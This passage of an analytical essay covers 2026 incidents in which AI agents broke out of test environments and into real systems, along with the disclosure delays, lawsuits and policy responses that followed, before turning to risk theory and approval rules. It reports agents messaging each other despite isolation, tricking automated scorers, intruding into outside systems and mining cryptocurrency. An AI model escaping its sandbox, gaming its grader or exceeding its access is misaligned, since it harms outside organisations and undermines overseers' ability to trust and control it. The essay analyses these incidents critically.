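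METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of its work at OpenAI. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove anything that was not already public. The investigation did not cover the earlier warnings in May, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident, so the researchers could not study the most serious question, which was why nobody had acted on the warnings.

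Within those limits, the researchers found things that OpenAI had not announced. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July that its models broke in to get the answers to their test, but the researchers concluded from the agents' written reasoning that most of the effort went into learning how the automatic scorer worked so that the agents could trick it. This is more worrying, because protecting every mechanism that checks a model's work is harder than hiding the answers to a test.

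METR admitted to a conflict of its own. Its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and this influenced some of their wording and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. The NTSB, which investigates air accidents in the United States, does not face this problem in the same form because it decides what to examine and can compel manufacturers to produce evidence.

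METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would need, among other things, full transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models and search their training data.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November to give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire deeper access to its models and systems. But Apollo can study only models and training periods that OpenAI has agreed to in advance, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026), and OpenAI can still withhold material to protect its security and intellectual property.

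### Ninety-seven days in Australia

The Australian case took longer to come out. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent doing harmless research on medical spending broke into a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read some non-public files, but OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that it might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it. OpenAI found the breach only during a retrospective review of billions of training and test runs, and had recorded it by 12 August. The company then waited until 10 September to e-mail an address where the public can report security flaws.

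ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the government's response from almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages. Nobody read OpenAI's e-mail for about 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident's impact "low" and closed the portal that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September, and Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, Australian time.

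The delay totalled 97 days. For up to 54 days nobody knew about the incident, then OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the agency, and the government took another 14 to tell the public. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports Albanese's criticism of the company's delay. This part of his criticism is fair. OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts".

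But Services Australia has been slower with its own breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* cites an audit of the 165 cases the agency had to report to the privacy regulator between 2018 and 2025. The agency reported 117 of them 50 days or more after learning of them. The comparison is imperfect, because those cases involved personal data and often many customers, but it suggests that large organisations are generally slow to disclose.

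The government also wanted to control the news. On 18 September a minister's staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first, and the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The public knows this because Senator Fatima Payman requested the papers and the responsible minister tabled them on 23 November, five months after the breach.

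In one of the text messages, a ministerial adviser suggested informing Australia's AI Safety Institute "as we will get asked when they were advised", which shows accountability affecting officials before anyone had criticised them.

A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in Sydney on 6 October. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI's response "was not good enough" and that the company had learned to inform victims even when it had only partial information, according to ACS's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

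### Searching the old records

The Hugging Face case led other developers to check their own tests. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, according to ifeng. It announced them on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, although the cases went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. In the following weeks, Meta also said that one of its models had broken into a real system.

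Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life. Google appears to have confirmed the incident only after a newspaper reported it. The site describes this as the first known escape of its kind, but Anthropic's cases began earlier.

OpenAI's search has been the largest. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on having its models examine about 50 petabytes of records, and it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents, mostly in private. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later cited at least 80 incidents in a lawsuit, most of which had never been public. People outside OpenAI therefore know there were many incidents but have details of only a few.

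The American laboratories reported no such breaches in the first half of 2026, although several had already happened. The laboratories had not looked for breaches, and hardly any of the victims had noticed them. Hugging Face was unusual in having both the skill to detect an attack and a habit of publishing what it found.

### Did any law require disclosure?

EU law probably did not require a report in most of these cases. The duty to report serious incidents applies only once a model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, and the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part, so OpenAI may have owed the AI Office a report about that. But Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the investigating team, puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the activity at roughly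 5 per cent.

California's law does cover internal models, but most of the incidents it requires companies to report involve death or injury. Australia does not require companies to report AI incidents but is considering it. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Sydney hearing that they would welcome such a law. It would put them at little disadvantage, since they already promise to notify victims and it would also bind less open competitors.

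### Inquiries and pauses

American politicians reacted to press coverage as well as to the incidents. On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, demanded answers from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, after reporting in The New York Times (Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting*, 2026). The same day Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into the company, citing "new, disturbing evidence" (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

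Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, at which Altman declined to appear. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Hawley argued developers should pay for the damage their systems cause, but senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead. Reuters reported the same day that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating several AI companies. None of this had produced a new federal rule by the end of November.

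Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama sent a subpoena in August. On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued in California for an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November, accusing the company of unfair business practices and asking the court to make it change how it tests models. OpenAI replied that every large developer faces the same risks and that the state had singled it out.

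OpenAI has a point about incentives. It has published the longest account of its failures and notified the most victims, and it now faces the most lawsuits. Aviation's confidential reporting systems ease this problem, but they rely on separate investigators with legal powers for serious accidents, and the AI industry has no equivalent of either.

The companies began pausing work on their own before any official got them to change their behaviour. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model behind the attack. In August it held back some further training and delayed its next model, Astra, which it released in September. The Associated Press reported that late that month OpenAI paused training of its latest models after agents had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1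 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope in internal tests. Anthropic suspended outside security tests and some risky training for several weeks.

These pauses set the companies back in a race, so they were more than symbolic. But the executives who ordered them can end them without any outsider agreeing that the problem is solved.

The press contributed more to the correction than elections did. Journalists exposed one of the five cases and prompted senators to act on another. Voters do choose the attorneys general of Alabama and California, and the midterms gave Democrats the Senate. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reports that Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January, plans hearings on AI. But her immediate reason was a government audit of how chatbots could help terrorists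 plan attacks, and a Republican had already held a hearing on rogue agents.

The companies discovered most of the breaches themselves and chose when to disclose them, knowing that victims could publish and sue, that officials could demand their files, and that competitors and reporters were asking questions. A company in a country without those pressures could have found the same breaches and kept them private. People who argue that democracies are good at correcting errors usually credit newspapers and voters, but in this case an independent company that was free to publish what had happened to it did more.

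### The four intervals

The intervals for Hugging Face start on 26 May, when OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet, and those for the other cases start at the breach.

| Case | Insiders knew | Public told | Government acted | Rule revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About the same day | Of the attack: 51 days. Of its source: 56 days | About 13 weeks (Alabama's subpoena) | None yet |
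| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | 97 days | 88 days (closing the portal) | None yet; the government plans a law in 2027 |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Up to 4 months | Up to 4 months | Up to 6 months (FTC inquiry) | None yet |

Disclosure took weeks or months, whereas it took years after Windscale and the American germ tests. This comparison is slightly too favorable to the AI companies, because the incidents they disclosed did little harm, so they had less to hide.

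### Few reports from China

Chinese laboratories hardly appear in this record. The clearest case is an agent called ROME, which researchers connected with Alibaba described in a technical paper around the start of 2026. During training, it began mining cryptocurrency on their computers and opened a connection to an outside machine, though nobody had told it to do either. Alibaba's cloud security alarms alerted the team. The researchers volunteered this in a short passage of a long paper, so Chinese scientists can sometimes disclose such incidents.

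In a second case, Cohere, an AI company in Toronto, reported that a model from Alibaba's Qwen family had attempted an unauthorised connection to a server in China during testing. Two American senators cited the case in a letter to the White House, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). Cohere competes with Alibaba, and an attempted connection is much less serious than a break-in.

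On paper, China has a stricter reporting duty than the United States. Under rules that took effect in November 2025, most network operators must report a significant cyber incident to the authorities within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure must do so within one. A company that complied would notify its government far sooner than OpenAI notified Australia's. But the rules cover only incidents above certain thresholds, such as a leak of more than a million people's data, and the Medicare breach would probably have fallen below them. Officials can also keep the reports secret.

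Other Chinese rules discourage publicity. Since 2021 companies have had to report flaws in their software to the industry ministry within two days, and nobody may normally publish a flaw before a repair exists. That year an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used program, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too. A Chinese laboratory that found a breach by one of its agents would have this penalty in mind when deciding whom to tell.

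The planning agency may want more openness. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng promised faster work on an AI law and said that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. ifeng presented the announcement as a response to the American breaches, so China may again be learning from mistakes that others exposed. Wang set no deadline or penalty, and "disclose" could mean telling only the government.

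Few reports could mean that Chinese laboratories have had few incidents, perhaps because they isolate their agents better or test them less. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of dangerous abilities. A laboratory that never runs such tests avoids that risk, but it also won't learn what its model can do. Knowing how many of these tests each laboratory runs, and under what conditions, would help to show whether it has few incidents because it is careful or because it neglects testing.

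Chinese models may be weaker. Breaking out took skill and persistence over several days, and Chinese laboratories have less computing power for long training runs. Outsiders can check this more easily than the other explanations, because many Chinese developers publish their weights. Researchers could run Chinese and American models on the same impossible tasks in a sealed environment and compare how often they try to escape. If Chinese models of similar ability tried as often, it would be hard to believe that Chinese laboratories had fewer incidents.

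Alternatively, Chinese laboratories may be keeping incidents quiet. Hugging Face exposed OpenAI's agent, but most of the organisations that OpenAI contacted seem not to have known about the intrusions. The lack of reports from foreign victims is therefore weak evidence that Chinese agents have caused no similar incidents. Chinese victims would have less freedom to publish. The best evidence would be internal records, which could come from a former employee or from foreign files like those on flight 5735. A sudden rise in reports after a disclosure law took effect would also suggest that earlier incidents had gone unreported.

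It may also be that nobody in China has looked for such incidents. American companies reported none either until Hugging Face's announcement made them search their records. No Chinese laboratory is known to have announced a similar search, and until one does, its lack of reports is weak evidence that its agents have caused none.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

An AI agent that broke into a Chinese ministry or an American power company could look like a deliberate attack by the other country. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how either government would convince the other that a break-in was an accident. Trump and Xi agreed in September on a direct channel for AI incidents, partly because of this danger.

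Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House's account of the agreement does not define an incident. The United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, a standard that the Medicare breach would probably not have met. Neither side has announced who would answer messages sent through the channel.

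On 10 November, a week before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a channel for reporting serious incidents as part of his plans but did not say it was operating, according to VOA. There was no public sign at that point that it was.

Even with a working line, the two governments could share only what they knew. The US government has no general power to make a laboratory report an internal breach, so it might not learn of one for weeks. The Chinese government might hear within hours if the incident met the reporting threshold. But to pass the news on, it would have to admit a Chinese failure to its main rival, when it has not yet told even the families of those killed on flight 5735 why the aircraft crashed.

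## When a mistake cannot be undone

Every organisation that an AI agent broke into in 2026 could repair its systems afterwards, and the laboratories could change how they tested their models. Popper's case for democracy also depends on mistakes being repairable. Voters judge a government after living with its mistakes, so enough of them must survive to vote, and the next government must be able to repair the damage. The main objection to the error-correction argument is that some technologies may not allow this. If the first serious mistake kills most people or releases something that nobody can call back, a free press can report the mistake but cannot help anyone correct it.

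### Where trial and error fails

People usually manage risk by trial and error. They watch what happens, limit the damage and change the rules to make a repeat less likely, as Americans did after Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that this does not work for existential risks, which he defines as those that threaten either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Nobody would get a chance to learn from the failure, so governments would have to foresee the danger, win support for acting against a harm that nobody has seen, and get their precautions right enough the first time.

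He doubts that many institutions can do this consistently. One difficulty is that the analysis behind a reassuring estimate may be wrong. Suppose engineers calculate that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance. The chance of a hidden flaw in their calculation is probably far higher, so most of the real risk comes from the possible flaw. Soviet engineers made this kind of mistake when they assumed that the conditions that made Chernobyl's control rods dangerous would never occur.

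Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts at foresight could increase risk, because officials can use speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties.

### Policing everyone

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than wise policy. He asks readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might ban nuclear physics and confiscate glass, but the secret would leak or other scientists would rediscover it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would use such a weapon whatever the punishment.

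Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless states become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

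To show what such policing could involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software classifies what each wearer is doing, and officers watch the suspicious cases and can send the police. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 a year per person, less than 1 per cent of world output. A government could not build it in the hours or days between a discovery and its misuse, so the system would have to be in place beforehand, perhaps on standby.

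Bostrom does not say whether anyone should build such a surveillance system. He writes that it could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* goes further and argues that empowering a global government probably increases existential risk overall. Its author later conceded, in a discussion of the paper, that Bostrom had offered only one reason for surveillance, to be weighed against others. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world vulnerable in this way and worries about relying too much on governance.

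The argument supports authoritarian government less than it seems to. Bostrom wants a state that can reliably stop acts that more than 99 per cent of people strongly condemn, and voters who had just seen several cities destroyed would probably demand one. Watching citizens also doesn't help if the government itself creates the danger. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme through dozens of institutes under civilian cover. The military already knew about the programme, so it would have learned nothing new by making every citizen wear a surveillance tag.

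### Warnings and resilience

Defenders of trial and error reply that the first mistake is rarely the worst. A valve stuck open at Davis-Besse before the same thing happened at Three Mile Island, and a reactor near Leningrad had an accident before Chernobyl. A technology that could destroy a civilisation, they argue, would probably cause smaller disasters first, and these would alert the public.

But in both of those cases, people who knew about the first accident failed to prevent the second. Bostrom similarly points out that both superpowers accepted the danger of nuclear war throughout the Cold War, yet achieved only limited disarmament. Some dangers may also give no warning. An engineered virus might spread around the world before its first victims fell ill. An AI system that recognised when it was being tested could behave well during the tests. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging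 Face spent most of their effort learning how to trick the software that scored them.

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation (predicting dangers and preventing them) with resilience (coping with dangers after they appear). He thought anticipation suited well-understood dangers but preferred resilience against uncertain ones, because a government that spends its money on the wrong threat has less left for the right one. He also attacked "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try anything until they have proved it safe. He argued that small trials teach people how to deal with surprises, so a society that bans them becomes poorer and less safe.

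The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar case for AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades because organisations adopt new tools slowly. That would leave time to notice harm and respond. They want governments to strengthen defences that work against any attacker. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies because that would create single points of failure.

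The incidents of 2026 support part of this. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself and analysed it with an openly available Chinese model. But OpenAI's agents had been getting onto the internet for weeks before its leaders understood the problem, so Narayanan and Kapoor may be too optimistic about the time available. Wildavsky's argument for resilience also has a limit, since people can recover from a disaster only if some of them survive it.

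### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why governments struggle to time their rules. When a technology is new, they could change it easily but do not know enough about its effects. Once the effects are clear, firms, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol is an example. Workers who made the lead additive died of poisoning in 1924, soon after the petrol went on sale. The United States did not fully ban it for road vehicles until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

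AI regulators have run into the same dilemma. The European Commission drafted the AI Act before ChatGPT existed, and the European Parliament and the member states had to add duties for general-purpose models later. China's regulators acted within months of ChatGPT's release but had to drop several impossible demands from their first draft. Having few veto players lets a government act early but doesn't help it decide what to do.

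Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. In AI, this favours models that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can switch them off. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people keep copies, and no government, however decisive, can recall them all. Bostrom advises slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, though he admits, citing Collingridge, that this is difficult to do well.

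### One ruler or many

An authoritarian ruler can also make a mistake that nobody can undo. Raaj Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, compares a country to a fortune. A bad investment manager can lose all of it if he runs it alone, but only his share if many managers divide it. Even if the average return is the same, results vary far more with one manager. Sah contrasts Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore with Idi Amin's Uganda. He adds that falling below a threshold can harm a country for many years, so the damage one bad dictator does can long outlast his rule.

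When harm is irreversible, the worst result matters more than the average, so a government with erratic results is poorly suited to preventing it. But Sah's comparison assumes that each manager can lose only one share. If any manager could lose the whole fortune, more managers would make ruin more likely. Dangerous technologies can work this way, because one careless laboratory may endanger everyone.

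### One approval or two

Sah had already studied this problem with another economist, Joseph Stiglitz, in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), which compares two ways of arranging judges who sometimes make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval from two judges in turn. In what they call a polyarchy, either judge can approve it alone, so a project that one rejects gets a second chance.

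If each judge independently approves a project with probability p, the hierarchy approves it with probability p². The polyarchy rejects the project only if both judges do, so its probability of approval is 1 − (1 − p)², or p(2 − p). The table is for judges who approve 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones.

| Rule | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
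| One judge decides | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Both judges must approve | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Either judge may approve | 0.96 | 0.51 |

The better rule depends on how common bad projects are and how much harm they do compared with the benefit of good ones. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) combines these into one ratio, the expected cost of accepting bad projects divided by that of rejecting good ones. If good and bad projects are equally common and matter equally, the ratio is 1. With the judges in the table, the looser rule accepts an additional 32% of all good projects and 42% of all bad ones, so requiring two approvals is better whenever the ratio is above about 0.76 (0.32 / 0.42).

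If a bad project could do permanent harm, the ratio is enormous, and even a third or fourth approval may be worthwhile. Sah and Stiglitz (1984) thought the conditions favouring polyarchies were more plausible, but they were considering projects that merely lose money. However, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that organisations requiring unanimous approval rarely act on new options.

Sah and Stiglitz were comparing bureaucratic and market economies and set aside any link with democracy, but a democracy uses both rules. A bill must pass every veto point, so two such judges would block more than a third of good safety laws. In most industries, however, any firm may launch a product, even one that a rival has rejected as too dangerous. If five firms judged independently, a bad product would reach the market 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Unless it makes special arrangements,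 a democracy therefore screens safety laws more strictly than products, which is the wrong way round if a product can do permanent harm.

An authoritarian leader who decides alone resembles the single judge in the table, and would adopt more good rules than the legislature but also more than three times as many bad ones.

Either kind of state can choose a stricter arrangement for products. Democracies require official approval before a company sells a new medicine or an airline flies a new type of aircraft. China requires it before a chatbot opens to the public but not before a laboratory trains a model. Sah and Stiglitz also show that letting a project proceed unless one of two judges objects is equivalent to requiring both to approve it, if coordinating takes no effort. A regulator that can stop a launch in time could therefore protect the public just as well as one that issues licences.

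The second approval helps only if the second judge checks independently. If that judge merely copies the first, 30 per cent of bad projects pass instead of 9 per cent. Boeing employees did much of the FAA's checking of the 737 MAX, and China's regulator relied on the FAA in turn. Sah and Stiglitz also found that, in their model, each office in a hierarchy sets a lower standard than a firm in a polyarchy would, because it knows that the other office will check as well.

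### An invented example

The balance between preventing mistakes and correcting them depends on how quickly a mistake becomes permanent. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this. In it, a state makes a dangerous mistake with probability e. Each month, the state catches and corrects the mistake with probability d. If it doesn't, the mistake becomes permanent that month with probability q. Otherwise, the state tries again the next month.

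In any month, correction has chance d and permanent harm has chance (1 − d)q. A month in which neither happens only postpones the outcome. The chance that correction comes first is therefore d / (d + (1 − d)q), or d / (d + q − dq), and the chance of lasting harm is:

e(1 − d / (d + q − dq))

The table compares an open state that errs often but corrects itself quickly (e = 0.5, d = 0.5) with a decisive state that errs less often but is slow to find its mistakes (e = 0.2, d = 0.1). The last column shows how low the decisive state's e would have to be to match the open state.

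| q | Average time for an uncaught mistake to become permanent | Lasting harm, open state | Lasting harm, decisive state | Decisive state's e needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 months | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 2 months | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 month | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The open state is much safer when mistakes take many months to become permanent. The two states are equally safe at a q of about 0.48, and the decisive state is safer at higher values. Even at q = 1, each state has one chance to catch the mistake before it becomes permanent. If the harm were permanent at once, catching it would not help, and the comparison would be 0.5 for the open state against 0.2 for the decisive state.

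Chernobyl belongs near the top of the table because engineers knew about the reactor's rod fault for more than two years before the explosion. Covid-19 belongs near the bottom, since an infected traveller reached Thailand about a month after the first known patients fell ill.

The model assumes that the decisive state makes far fewer mistakes, which favours that state. If it made mistakes as often as the open state, its chance of lasting harm would be higher in every row, at 0.16, 0.41 and 0.45. The model also treats every month alike, whereas organisations that have ignored one warning often ignore the next.

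Better prediction and stricter approval lower e, a free press and independent inspectors raise d, and Wildavsky's resilience lowers q. Halving e always halves the risk, but the benefit of raising d depends on q. Raising the open state's d from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts its risk by about two-thirds when q is 0.05 but only by half when q is 1.

Permanent harm can also cross borders. If both states build the same technology and q is 1, the chance that at least one of them causes lasting harm is about 0.39 (1 − 0.75 × 0.82), higher than for either state alone. A cautious country could still be harmed by its neighbour's mistakes, which is why Bostrom wants stronger global governance as well as better policing.

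### Does AI change what rulers know?

AI may change d. Harari thought AI could relieve the information overload at the centre of a dictatorship. If AI raised the decisive state's d to 0.3, and a flood of false material lowered the open state's d to 0.3 as well, then even at q = 0.05 the decisive state would be safer, with 0.02 compared with 0.05 for the open state.

In *Spirals of Delusion*, the political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) expect AI to mislead autocrats. Machine learning appeals to rulers who lack elections because it seems to show them what their subjects think. But the essay, as quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*, warns that AI can harm autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies". If a model learns from what people dare to write and the government acts on its output, the next round of data will be even further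 from the truth.

*Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) describes how censorship and propaganda distort the data that AI models learn from. Censors delete posts, governments pay for posts that praise them, and citizens censor themselves. The government-backed Chinese encyclopaedia Baidu Baike has more than 27 million entries, while Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks, has 1.3 million. When asked why Mao was a great leader, ChatGPT praised him more in Chinese than in English. A ruler who used such a model to learn what people thought would get back much of his own propaganda, as Mao got back his own harvest targets in the reports of 1958.

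*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, Journal of Democracy, 2026) describes "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". Software that looks for dangerous people needs a threshold for raising an alarm. A low threshold flags many innocent people, and a high one misses real opponents. Suppose a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are threats. It will flag about ten threats and some 10,000 innocent people. The government must then ignore the alarms or anger the innocent, and Anastasopoulos and Lian think it tends to swing between the two. Their example is China's health codes, which restricted where people could go during the pandemic. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them from travelling to a protest.

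Their claim that better AI can only move this problem around is too strong. At 99.99 per cent accuracy, the same scan would flag only about 100 innocent people, few enough for the police to check. Their point about officials is more convincing. When leaders demand stability, local officials hide alarming data, as officials in Wuhan did when they kept early Covid cases out of the national reporting system. When leaders demand vigilance, local officials exaggerate the data instead.

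Other researchers think AI makes autocrats stronger. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that surveillance makes censorship, repression and buying off opponents cheaper and more precise, and produces data for building better AI. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying people the state already suspects. But a ruler who learns more about his opponents does not necessarily correct more mistakes. The 2021 paper also finds that better surveillance lets a government spend less on the public and still reduce the risk of revolt by the same amount. AI could therefore give a ruler better information but less reason to act on it, because he can stop protests early without fixing what people are protesting about.

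AI might help more with data that do not come from frightened people, such as radiation readings or virus levels in sewage, though officials can still withhold those data.

Democracies face a different problem. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that manipulated information makes it harder for a society to agree on facts and solve problems. Farrell and colleagues also expect disinformation and biased software to damage the feedback that elections and public debate provide. But OpenAI has used its own models to search its records and found many breaches it had missed at the time. AI may therefore help people in a democracy find mistakes but make it harder for them to agree that these are mistakes.
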